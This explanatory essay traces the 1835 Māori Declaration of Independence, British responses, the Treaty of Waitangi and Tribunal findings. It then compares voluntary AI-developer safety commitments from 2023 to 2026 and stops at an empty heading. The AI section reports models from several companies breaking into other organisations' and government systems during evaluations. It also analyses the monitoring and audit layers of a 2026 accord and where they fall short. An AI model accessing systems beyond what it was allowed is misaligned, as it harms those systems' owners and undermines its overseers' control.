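Both sides held back to some extent. Joel Polack, who lived at Kororāreka, described them firing hundreds of thousands of shots, usually from a safe distance. William Hobson, captain of a warship that Bourke sent at Busby's request, reported that the two sides once agreed to move the fighting further from the settlements in case they hit a European by accident.

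The confederation apparently played no part in making peace. Missionaries, McDonnell and Hobson all tried to mediate, but Polack credited Nene and other Hokianga chiefs. Kinship ties had drawn people into the war, but these chiefs were equally related to both sides and did not want to join in. Hobson agreed with Polack, and added that the death of a southern chief had restored the balance between the two alliances, so both could stop with their mana intact.

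In the declaration, the signers had promised laws for peace. They had not expressly promised to stop fighting each other, although Busby had urged them at the meeting to put aside their "petty jealousies". If the Tribunal is right that they meant these laws mainly for dealings with Europeans, the war did not breach article 3. The care that both sides took to avoid hitting settlers fits that interpretation. But the English text contains no such limit, so officials in Sydney and London, who had only that text, could easily conclude that the confederation had failed at its main task. Hobson reported that the chiefs had no government whatsoever and could not meet at any time "without danger of bloodshed".

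### Did the chiefs go on meeting?

In 1840 the legislative council in Sydney asked Busby whether the confederation had ever met on its own initiative, or had ever collectively exercised sovereign power. He answered no to both, and most European writers have accepted his answers.

One document complicates his answer. In mid-1837, after four Europeans were accused of robbing and trying to murder a trader, Captain John Wright, Busby asked a committee of chiefs to sign a warrant to arrest two of the men and deport them to Sydney. He said Te Whakaminenga had appointed the committee. Apart from the declaration itself, the Tribunal knew of no other act of Te Whakaminenga in the written record.

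If the confederation did appoint a committee, at least some of its members must have met or consulted each other. It seems more likely, though, that Busby picked a few cooperative chiefs and gave them a grand title, since he had no power to arrest anyone himself and needed some authority for sending the men away. Still, the only recorded act concerned crimes by Europeans, which is the kind of business the Tribunal thought the chiefs had in mind for the yearly meetings.

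Ngāpuhi witnesses told the Tribunal that the chiefs kept meeting after 1835, but without Busby. Kiharoa Parker said they met in the harvest season, and that Busby and the missionaries were either not invited or chose not to come. According to Erima Henare, hapū took turns hosting because the people at Waitangi had by then lost almost all their land. Emma Gibbs-Smith said some meetings took place at Waitangi, a few hundred metres from Busby's house, on half an acre that the chief Te Kēmara had given for a paremata (parliament). The place is now called Te Tou Rangatira.

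Busby's denial is weak evidence against these accounts, because chiefs had told him that they would not meet at his house again and had no obligation to tell him where else they met. But the accounts, which name places and hosts, do not date any particular meeting between 1836 and 1839 or describe a decision made at one. Missionaries had written about the political business done at earlier hahunga, but the Tribunal cites no similar description of a regional assembly after 1835.

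Merata Kawharu, whose research the Tribunal also considered, gave an estimate between the two positions. She thought senior chiefs from the whole region may have met a handful of times, and smaller groups met locally. They had "no great incentive" to do more, because most conflicts were local and the hapū could settle them in the usual ways. Her account is plausible and would explain why the meetings left so little trace.

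### The dispute over whether the confederation was real

Several well-known historians have dismissed the confederation. NZHistory quotes Michael King's view that the declaration "had no reality" because New Zealand had no "national indigenous power structure". Paul Moon wrote that Busby was trying to fabricate a modern nation state where none had existed, and that the chiefs soon found there were "no teeth in their agreement". Claudia Orange is less dismissive. She thought the confederation was meant to shore up British influence, but that the chiefs were "shrewd enough" to see what they could gain from an alliance with Britain.

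The claimants and several other scholars object that this judges Māori government by a European standard. Lawyers for Ngāti Hine argued that Busby and his superiors had expected the chiefs to "mimic British modes of governance" and meet at a fixed time in a kind of local parliament, when they already had their own arrangements. Manuka Henare said the chiefs had no parliament in the sense of a formal elected body that meets regularly in one place, but had long had one in the sense of any gathering where people make decisions for the common good. According to NZHistory's summary, Vincent O'Malley emphasises that later movements for Māori unity based claims to self-determination on the declaration, which suggests that it had some significance. The Spinoff's *On this day in 1835* (2025), an opinion piece, similarly argues that the yearly lawmaking did not take the form of a Westminster-style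 parliament, but the hapū went on developing new ways of working together.

The Crown argued before the Tribunal that the declaration was meant to create a supreme legislature, which most of the claimants denied. But both sides accepted that chiefs from different hapū had met to discuss important matters before 1835, and that the hapū remained autonomous afterwards. Neither side claimed that the confederation had ever governed the north as a legislature with power over its members. Nobody disputes that signers fought each other in 1837. The remaining disputes are over whether the chiefs' meetings amounted to a government, whether they were meetings of one continuing body, and how often the chiefs met after 1835.

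King was right that there was no national power structure, but few of the claimants said there had been one. They described an alliance of northern hapū that worked by consent, which could have existed without a national government. Moon's point about the lack of enforcement power is stronger, since the chiefs had made it themselves on the day they signed.

The objection about European standards also has a limit, because the chiefs promised a yearly lawmaking rūnanga at Waitangi in the Māori text as well. If the oral accounts are correct, they kept meeting, though often elsewhere. But no law from any of these meetings has been found.

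## What Britain did with the declaration, and what it secured later

Governor Bourke and his council in Sydney replied to the declaration on 12 February 1836, before the first yearly congress was due. They welcomed it as a step towards "a regular form of Government" and commended Busby for using the alarm over de Thierry. But they rejected the chiefs' claim in article 2 to be the only lawmakers, because they thought Busby had included it to undermine the Hokianga ban on spirits.

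Bourke also misread the article as requiring other tribes to get the signers' consent before making laws, a requirement he called "altogether premature and imprudent". As the Waitangi Tribunal points out, the chiefs had claimed no power south of Hauraki, the district around the River Thames. Bourke ordered Busby to clear any future proposal with him before putting it to the chiefs.

Busby wrote to de Thierry, whom the chiefs wanted to keep out, warning him that trying to land would be "madness" and would meet "the most spirited resistance from the whole population". By about March 1836 de Thierry was telling the missionaries that people had misunderstood him and that he only wanted to be a friend. He arrived in late 1837 and could not establish even his land claim. The warning may have changed his tone, but even without a written declaration, the chiefs had enough fighters to keep him from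 ruling them.

### Lord Glenelg's conditional promise

Busby had also written to London, and Lord Glenelg, the minister for the colonies, replied through Bourke on 25 May 1836. Glenelg repeated what the chiefs had declared, including the union of their tribes "into One State", without saying whether he agreed. He told Bourke to assure the chiefs that the King would use "every Opportunity of showing His Goodwill". The King would also give them "such Support and Protection" as was consistent with "a due Regard to the just Rights of others" and "the Interests of His Majesty's Subjects".

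In Glenelg's dispatch, the phrase about the just rights of others limits what the King was offering, though one official history website treats it as praise for the declaration. The chiefs had asked the King to protect their independence, and Glenelg promised to do so only where this did not conflict with other people's rights or British interests. He did not say who the others were, and he left Britain to judge when its own subjects' interests should come first.

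Glenelg wrote again in August 1836, commending Busby for responding to de Thierry but agreeing with Bourke's criticism of article 2. Busby protested that he would have written the article the same way even if the Hokianga ban had never existed.

Historians disagree about what Britain had accepted. Samuel Carpenter points out that the Crown never formally assented to the declaration or published it in its official gazette, and he does not think Glenelg endorsed an independent New Zealand state. The legal historian Paul McHugh thinks Britain "accepted straight-forwardly" that Māori were sovereign. These views are closer than they look, because McHugh also says that officials were not persuaded by Busby's idea of a single confederated sovereignty. Britain recognised that Māori were independent but did not accept that the confederation held that independence.

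Britain had already recognised the chiefs' independence. It had sent them a Resident, accepted their flag and refused to legislate for New Zealand on the ground that it was a foreign country. The Tribunal concluded that the replies of 1836 were consistent with this position but "did nothing to extend it". The chiefs gained no new rights, but a reply in the King's name to their own document was useful evidence of their independence.

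The chiefs may never have heard the reply. Glenelg's message did not reach Busby until January 1837, when the north was unsettled and he feared that any meeting would end in bloodshed. He never called the chiefs together to hear it, and the records of William Colenso, the mission printer, do not show that he printed it.

Independence did have one practical effect in 1836. When Busby asked for 100 soldiers to punish the killings at his house, Bourke answered that sending them would amount "to an invasion of an independent state". He thought it would be wrong to kill people under British law when they did not owe it obedience. Refusing also saved him the expense of an expedition, and he said he might have acted if British interests had really been at stake. Like Glenelg, he respected Māori independence as long as doing so required little of Britain.

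### Who called it a "paper pellet"

The best-known British comment on the declaration came from Sir George Gipps, Bourke's successor, in 1840, more than four years after the signing. Gipps called it a "paper pellet fired off at the Baron de Thierry" and, in the same passage, "silly" and "unauthorized". Some accounts wrongly attribute the "paper pellet" remark to Bourke, which would make it part of the first official response.

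By then, British policy had changed, and Gipps had a reason to belittle the declaration, because a sovereign New Zealand would have weakened his case for a new law. The law would let his government investigate settlers' claims to have bought land from Māori. He claimed that a people without a settled government had only a "qualified dominion" over their country, or a mere right to occupy it. If so, they could not give a private buyer full ownership, and the Crown could decide which purchases to honour.

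### Why policy changed between 1837 and 1839

In May 1837 Edward Gibbon Wakefield chaired the London meeting that led to the New Zealand Association. Under his theory of colonisation, a company would buy land cheaply, sell it at a high price to settlers with capital, and use the profit to bring out labourers. The labourers could not afford land at first, so they would have to work for wages. The Waitangi Tribunal's *The British Move Towards Annexation*, a chapter of its 2014 report, traces how the Association and two reports from New Zealand pushed the government towards annexation.

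Even the Association accepted that it needed a treaty with Māori. In its first pamphlet, it said that Britain had "virtually, not to say formally" acknowledged Māori independence, and cited Busby's appointment and the recognition of the flag. The Church Missionary Society opposed the whole plan because it expected settlers to harm Māori and disrupt the missions. Glenelg, a former vice-president of the society, was inclined to agree. On 15 December 1837 he told the Association that Britain had "no legal or moral right to establish a Colony in New Zealand" unless the inhabitants freely consented.

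In a dispatch of 16 June 1837, during the war in the Bay of Islands, Busby wrote that "district after district has become void of its inhabitants" and that the whole country might soon have no Māori left. He again proposed a British protectorate and used the declaration to justify it. He argued that the chiefs had acquired the rights of a sovereign power by forming a confederation, and were therefore "competent to become parties to a Treaty with a Foreign Government".

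The British government ignored the protectorate plan, but the account of depopulation had a great effect. On 20 December Glenelg, citing "the most recent and authentic sources", told the Association that it could settle New Zealand under a royal charter. He said British colonisation was already happening, and the only choice left was whether it would be lawless and "fatal to the natives" or organised. The historian Peter Adams thinks Busby's report ended Glenelg's belief that the missions could protect Māori if Britain kept settlers out. Political pressure probably contributed, since the government needed the support of Lord Durham, the Association's chairman, and the prime minister had asked a colleague to make up Glenelg's mind.

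Busby's dispatch was inaccurate. The missionary society disputed his claim that Māori were dying out on its stations, and William Hobson, the naval captain who had visited during the war, thought Busby's account was too grim. Busby still wanted troops, which gave him a strong reason to describe the worst. Even so, the dispatch did more to end Māori independence than the declaration he had drafted did to protect it.

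The Association did not get its charter, because its leaders refused Glenelg's condition that they invest their own money. They took a bill to Parliament instead and lost by 92 votes to 32 in June 1838. One member objected that New Zealand was as independent of Britain as France was. William Gladstone, the future prime minister, said there was no evidence that the chiefs had parted with any of their sovereignty.

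In a report that reached London in February 1838, Hobson proposed a more modest plan. Māori would hand Britain small territories around the main settlements by treaty. Each of these "factories" would have a magistrate and a prison. Officials liked the idea for most of that year but did little about it. When they asked Hobson for details in January 1839, he said that the land between the factories would remain without law and open to France, and he now preferred that Britain take the whole country.

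James Stephen, the senior official at the Colonial Office, was more cautious. In 1838 he wrote that the declaration had "failed to answer the purposes contemplated in its adoption", meaning that it had not united the tribes in one state. Yet in an early draft of Hobson's instructions, probably from around the end of that year, he proposed to take only the districts where British subjects lived and to influence the rest through a confederation of chiefs. He thought taking the whole country would be "a needless encroachment on the rights of the Aborigines".

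A land company made officials hurry. Some of the Association's members had formed a new company and bought a ship, the *Tory*. In March 1839 they learned that the Crown intended to control all land sales in New Zealand, which would have forced them to pay about 500 times what they could offer Māori. Wakefield advised them to buy before the government arrived, telling them, "Possess yourselves of the soil & you are secure". On 29 April the company informed the Colonial Office that the *Tory* would sail the following week.

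Glenelg's successor, Lord Normanby, had to act quickly. Creating a new colony might have needed an act of Parliament, which would have taken time, so officials decided to extend New South Wales instead. In June the Queen changed that colony's boundaries to include any part of New Zealand that she might acquire.

Officials and witnesses before Parliament often cited the lack of a congress as proof that Māori could not govern themselves. This strengthened the case for intervention but did not cause the intervention, because the company wanted land regardless of how the chiefs governed.

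### Why Britain asked for a treaty

Normanby signed Hobson's instructions on 14 August 1839. In them he stated that the Māori title "to the soil and to the sovereignty of New Zealand is indisputable" and that Britain had solemnly recognised it. The government was changing its policy, "with extreme reluctance", because more than 2,000 British subjects had settled there by early 1838 and several hundred more were on their way. Hobson was to ask for sovereignty over "the whole or any parts" of the country, but could take it only with the "free and intelligent consent" of Māori, expressed in their own way.

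Normanby then qualified this recognition, writing that Britain acknowledged New Zealand as a sovereign state only so far as it could do so for "numerous, dispersed, and petty tribes" who could not act or even deliberate together. He called their independence "little more than nominal", but said the acknowledgement was still "binding on the faith of the British Crown". Claudia Orange thinks Normanby had to recognise Māori independence and negate it at the same time, to satisfy both the colonisers and their opponents.

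The recognition therefore determined how Britain would try to take control. When the Treasury approved the money in July, it also made annexation "strictly contingent" on the chiefs agreeing to cede their territory.

Britain also had practical reasons to seek the chiefs' consent. Normanby told Hobson that he could not have any soldiers, and Māori far outnumbered settlers. Hobson would have needed the chiefs' agreement even if Britain had never recognised their independence.

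The best evidence of how far this policy depended on the declaration is a letter from Hobson of 1 August 1839. He observed that only chiefs from the northern part of the North Island had signed the declaration, and that the King's letter about the flag had gone only to them. He argued that Britain had more freedom in the South Island, where it could rely on Captain Cook's discovery, than in a neighbouring state that it had recognised as "free and independent". He asked permission to raise the British flag in the South Island without a treaty.

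Normanby agreed that Hobson could claim the South Island by discovery if southern Māori proved incapable of making a treaty. In May 1840 Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the North Island on the ground that the chiefs had ceded it, and over the South Island on the ground of discovery. At least in Hobson's mind, then, the declaration helped to identify which Māori Britain might not need consent from.

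This evidence is limited because Hobson also thought southern Māori were few and "wild savages", a prejudice that might have led him to make the same request even without the declaration. Normanby required consent throughout the North Island, although most of its chiefs had never signed the declaration, and some southern chiefs did sign the treaty in 1840. The declaration followed the flag and Busby's appointment. It was one of several acts that made Britain's policy of recognising Māori independence hard to reverse, and perhaps not the most important.

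Officials doubted whether the chiefs' consent would be informed. In July 1839 Stephen drafted a paragraph saying that Māori did not distinguish sovereignty from ownership of land, and might think that giving up one meant giving up the other. A junior minister, Henry Labouchere, struck out the paragraph without recording why, and Hobson probably never saw it.

### The signers' place in the Treaty of Waitangi

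Hobson reached the Bay of Islands at the end of January 1840. Earlier that month he had described the declaration to Gipps as a failed experiment that the chiefs had "little understood". Yet he organised his first meeting around it. In a dispatch of 5 February he reported that he had printed notices in Māori calling together "the Chiefs of the Confederation" and the high chiefs "who had not yet signed the Declaration of Independence". *Proposals of Mr. Sydney David Taiwhanga, M.H.R., for the Colonization and Settlement*, an 1887 pamphlet by a Māori member of Parliament, reprinted this dispatch.

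The treaty used the same two groups. In article 1 of the English text, "the Chiefs of the Confederation of the United Tribes of New Zealand" and the independent chiefs who had not joined cede all their rights and powers of sovereignty to the Queen. The Māori text also names the confederation first, as Te Whakaminenga. Britain had doubted for four years that the confederation existed as a government, but it was willing to accept a transfer of power from it. According to the Tribunal, the British view by 1840 was that if the chiefs could assemble to declare their sovereignty, they could also assemble to give it up.

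The Māori wording also made the declaration important. Henry Williams, who had translated the declaration, also translated the treaty, with help from his son. For the sovereignty that the chiefs were to give the Queen, he used kāwanatanga, a weaker term than the kīngitanga and mana he had used in 1835. Article 2 used rangatiratanga, the declaration's word for independence, in guaranteeing the chiefs tino rangatiratanga, or full chiefly authority, over their lands, homes and treasures.

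A chief who knew both texts could therefore conclude that the Queen would get a governor and the chiefs would keep what they had declared in 1835. Hōne Heke, who had signed the declaration, was the first to sign the treaty on 6 February, and more than 500 chiefs had signed by the end of the year. Most had not signed the declaration and probably had no chance to compare the wording, so what Hobson, the missionaries and other chiefs told them must have mattered more. But the comparison is strong evidence that Williams had a better term for sovereignty available, because he had already used it.

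### How later Māori movements used the declaration

Te Wherowhero was the last to sign the declaration, in 1839, and refused to sign the treaty a year later. In 1858 he became the first leader of the Kīngitanga, the movement of tribes that united under a Māori king to keep their land and authority. His descendant Te Amohia McQueen told the Tribunal that he had signed the declaration to affirm the mana of people and land, and that it "reaffirmed" kīngitanga. His signature and the shared word "kīngitanga" link the movement to the 1835 declaration. They do not show that he was already thinking of a Māori king when he signed, since nobody recorded his reasons and he may have signed because of his relatives by marriage in the north.

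The Kotahitanga (unity) movement also claimed a right to self-government that predated the treaty. It held a yearly Māori parliament from 1892 to 1902, which was closer to the congress in article 3 of the declaration than any meeting chiefs are known to have held in the 1830s. O'Malley notes that such movements based claims on the declaration. The colonial government did not accept these claims, and a bill in the 1890s to give Māori their own lawmaking powers failed.

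Other New Zealanders remembered the document differently. William Pember Reeves, a politician and historian, dismissed it in 1898 as a "comical scheme". *One Hundred Years Ago* (1935), a centenary editorial in the Otago Daily Times, called it "not of outstanding importance in itself" but one of the steps towards British sovereignty. In 1958 another historian, Alexander McLintock, described Māori sovereignty as a "fiction". The Tribunal objected that such judgements repeat the reasons Britain gave for setting the declaration aside. This is a fair criticism of Reeves and McLintock, but it does not answer historians who ask whether the congress ever worked.

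### The Tribunal's findings and the Crown's position

In its 2014 report, the Tribunal found that the chiefs who signed the declaration were asserting their sovereignty and independence. It also found that this sovereignty remained with each hapū, so the declaration did not create a single state. Its best-known finding was that the northern chiefs who signed the treaty in February 1840 did not cede sovereignty. It found that they had agreed to share power with a governor, who would control British subjects while the chiefs kept authority over their own people and territory.

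The Crown's lawyers agreed that the declaration was "a clear assertion of sovereignty and independence" by its signers and that Britain had claimed no sovereignty over New Zealand before 1835. But they argued that it was a unilateral act that Britain did not sign and that committed Britain to nothing. It also covered only the country north of Hauraki. The lawyers said Glenelg's reply would have "intensified" the relationship between the Crown and Māori.

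The Crown has not accepted the Tribunal's finding on the treaty. Christopher Finlayson, the minister in charge of treaty negotiations, said in 2014 that the Crown undoubtedly had sovereignty and that the report did not change this. His statement does not directly contradict the finding, because the Tribunal decided what the chiefs agreed to in February 1840 and left open how the Crown came to hold the power it has today. The Crown could govern effectively now even if the chiefs did not consent to give it that power.

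Some critics reject the finding. The historian Paul Moon, who had called the confederation toothless, said the Tribunal had got the country's basic history wrong. People who believe the chiefs ceded sovereignty often point to the debate of 5 February 1840, in which several speakers objected that a governor would stand above them. Te Kēmara said he might agree if he and the governor were to be equals, but not if the governor was to be up and he down.

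These speeches show that some chiefs understood the danger. However, Te Kēmara and other objectors signed the next day, so something must have reassured them, though no one can be sure what. The Tribunal thought Hobson and the missionaries had emphasised protection and the control of settlers without explaining that the Queen's law would override the chiefs' authority. The Māori text supports that reading, and so does the declaration. Less than five years earlier, many of the same men had used it to refuse to let foreigners make their laws, which makes it harder to believe that they knowingly gave up that power. They may have changed their minds, though, especially if they expected thousands of settlers to come.

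The second stage of the inquiry examined what the Crown did after 1840. The Waitangi Tribunal released the first part of its report online on 22 December 2022, after 26 hearings on 415 claims (Waitangi Tribunal, 2024). About 500 people came to Waitangi a year later to see the panel present the printed report. By then, the parties forming a new government had agreed to review the Tribunal's scope and purpose.

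In December 2025 the Tribunal published a further volume, on the twentieth century. According to Te Ao Māori News' *Tribunal*, it found that the Crown had denied northern Māori the authority the treaty guaranteed them. For example, the Crown set up Māori councils in 1900 but controlled them tightly, gave them little money and eventually took away their powers. Local authorities charged rates on Māori land, and unpaid rates contributed to its loss. The Tribunal again recommended that the Crown return all the land it owns in the district, pay substantial compensation and discuss new ways of sharing power.

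The Tribunal can order the return of certain former state-owned and forest land, but its other findings and recommendations generally do not bind the Crown. Te Ao Māori News notes that they carry moral and political weight and often influence settlements, legislation and Crown apologies. The chiefs' descendants have therefore won official support for their account of 1835 and 1840 from a body that, like the confederation, cannot enforce most of its decisions.

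### What the declaration secured, by date

| Date | What it secured or helped to secure | What it did not secure |
|---|---|---|
| February 1836 | Approval from Sydney as a step towards regular government | Acceptance of the chiefs' exclusive right to make laws |
| May 1836 | An acknowledgement in the King's name and a conditional offer of protection | Recognition of the confederation as a state, or protection where British interests conflicted with it |
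| 1836 | Perhaps some support for Bourke's view that sending troops would be an invasion | A lasting bar to British intervention |
| August 1839 | Together with the flag and Busby's appointment, a British decision to seek consent before taking the North Island | A decision to leave New Zealand independent |
| February 1840 | First place for the confederation's chiefs in Hobson's invitation and in the treaty | British acceptance that the chiefs kept their sovereignty |
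| 1858 to 1902 | A precedent for the Kīngitanga and Kotahitanga movements | Lawmaking power for a Māori parliament |
| 2014 | A Tribunal finding that the signers had declared their sovereignty, and evidence that they did not cede it in 1840 | The Crown's agreement that they had kept it |
| 2022 and December 2025 | Indirectly, support for claims about what the Crown did after 1840 | A binding order to share power |

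## What AI developers have promised jointly since 2023

The northern chiefs signed one declaration and added names to it over four years, whereas AI developers have backed a series of short texts, with a different set of companies each time. The table covers the five main texts, all voluntary.

| Text | Convenor | Companies | Who checks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biden administration | 7 at first, later 16 | The companies, which promise to publish reports | When regulations on substantially the same issues come into force |
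| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | 16 at first, later 20 | The companies, under policies they write themselves | No end date |
| Review of new models, June 2026 | Trump administration | 4 reported by August | The federal government | A company can stop taking part, and a president can revoke the order |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Trump administration | 6 | An in-house team, an auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | No end date reported; the signatories accept that law may follow |
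| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | King Charles III and the Ditchley Foundation | At least 6 contributed; accounts differ on whether they signed | Nobody announced | No end date announced |

### The White House commitments of 2023

President Joe Biden's administration announced the first text on 21 July 2023, with seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September. Longterm Wiki's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

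The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies made eight promises:

- to have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
- to share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- to protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy;
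- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do;
- to give priority to research on social harms such as bias;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises are much more exact than others. For AI-generated sound and images, the companies agreed that a hidden label should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. They exempted the default voices of AI assistants. On social harms, they agreed to "commit generally" to advancing safety research and protecting children. Outsiders can check whether a company published a report on a new model, but they can't easily tell when it has stopped prioritizing research on bias.

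The scope is also uncertain. Where a promise mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In July 2023 that meant models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. The companies did not make clear whether this frontier is fixed or moves with each release. If it is fixed, the promises cover nearly every leading model released since then. If it moves, a company does not have to red-team a new model or publish a report on it when the model is slightly weaker than a rival's.

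*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, pointed out other gaps. The companies did not say how the results of red-teaming would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger during testing, release the model anyway and still keep its promise to test. The companies also did not say when a developer should let the public download a model's weights, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the others.

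The companies intended their promises to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the Biden administration called the commitments a first step towards binding rules. The text does not specify which country's regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues. Congress was still at an impasse over AI law when Duball reported on the September 2026 accord. If only federal law counts, the 2023 commitments have not yet ended. But a company could argue that the European Union's AI Act, which has set duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, has already replaced some of those commitments.

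### The Frontier Model Forum

The second of the companies' eight promises was to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

Ee and O'Brien report that the Forum's aims include enabling independent, standardised tests of models and identifying good practice. The Forum can support research, give members a place to warn each other about flaws and threats, and publish guidance, which members are free to ignore. It has no power to inspect a member's models, delay a release or fine anyone.

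Exchanging warnings may still be valuable. Researchers had worried that competition law might limit safety cooperation between rival companies, and Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement of information sharing might ease this concern.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed at first, and four more joined later.

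Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In it, the developer sets thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its own thresholds.

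This is the strongest promise in the five texts because it is the only one that could require a company to give up a product. Its weakness is that the company itself chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, judges whether its safeguards are good enough, and can revise the framework later. The signatories agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risks, but did not have to involve them.

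Each company's framework under the Seoul text is public and more detailed than the joint promise, so outsiders can compare the company's conduct with its framework. But two companies can both keep the joint promise while accepting very different risks.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, its main feature is a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models" before release.

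The order also deals with software security more broadly. According to the accounting firm EY, it directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with other agencies to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones it finds and decide which to fix first. EY adds that White House officials and companies had raised concerns about the order's effect on innovation.

By early August, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had reportedly settled the terms with the government. The terms provide for testing up to 30 days before a model's public release. The companies also reportedly gained some influence over which models are covered.

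Of the five arrangements, only the review has a known checker that the company neither employs nor pays. But a company can release a model without submitting it, and influencing the definition of "covered" could help the company keep some models out of the review.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

Security incidents over the summer made a new pledge more urgent. Duball traces the latest push for safety to an OpenAI system's hacking of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. According to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), Google had admitted to a similar incident, and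 AI models had hacked some government agencies' systems.

The resulting accord is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to use it.

The White House convened the signatories, but the draft came from one of them, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that the idea grew out of a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) identifies the other person as Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape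 the wording.

Busby wrote the 1835 text for the chiefs to sign. A draft by a signatory has a different weakness, since its author is unlikely to ask for much that the other companies would find hard to accept. Zuckerberg said he wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

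#### Four layers of control

The accord is under 400 words, much shorter than the 2023 text. Its four points, which Mascellino calls layers, apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models.

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. These should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways.
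2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and sees that the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a model in training becomes dangerously good at hacking. The monitoring in the first layer should detect this. If it does not, the internal team and then the auditor have a chance to find the fault, and the board committee should make managers fix it. Banks use a similar arrangement, in which some staff manage risks and others check their work.

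The outside auditor is the main advance on the 2023 text. In that text, the companies promised to use independent experts for red-teaming but did not promise to let anyone audit their controls. Still, the company hires the auditor, whose reports go to a committee of the company's board. None of the published accounts of the accord mentions a duty to show those reports to the government or the public.

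The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. The chiefs made a similar promise to hold a yearly congress, but they fixed a season and a place for it.

#### What "morally binding" adds

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him describing it as "almost like a constitution, in a way". Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, was less impressed and said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

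Eric Barbry, a French lawyer interviewed by AFP, asked who would punish a company for breaking these principles. He considered the audit the strongest part of the accord but said it would not prevent incidents like those of the summer. He also thought companies could not simply ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation were growing. On that view, "morally binding" means that a signatory will find it awkward to be caught breaking the accord, and the accord's effect depends on whether anyone outside the company can catch it.

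The signatories of the 2026 accord accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. According to Mascellino, they committed themselves to the four steps whether or not a law follows, whereas the companies' 2023 promises were to last until regulation arrived. The 2026 promise is firmer on paper, but the administration behind it was less interested in legislating. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development.

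### The deadlines of December 2026 and January 2027

Trump had suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now deals with the companies. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October.

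The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and they agreed on several. Stan gives the deadlines as the White House published them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

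LaCasse makes these promises sound firmer by calling the deadlines binding, but also says that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the original report from the news site Semafor, which more accurately describes the accord as nonbinding. LaCasse also says the board committees are due by the end of January, but the White House wording commits the companies only to aim for a meeting, so a company whose committee had not met by then could say that it had tried.

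The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts in December may not yet have an agreed standard to measure the company against. The task force and the companies also had not fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's report.

The dates make the accord easier to check. By February 2027, a journalist or member of Congress will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits, so it will be harder to tell when one is late.

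### The Dumfries House Principles

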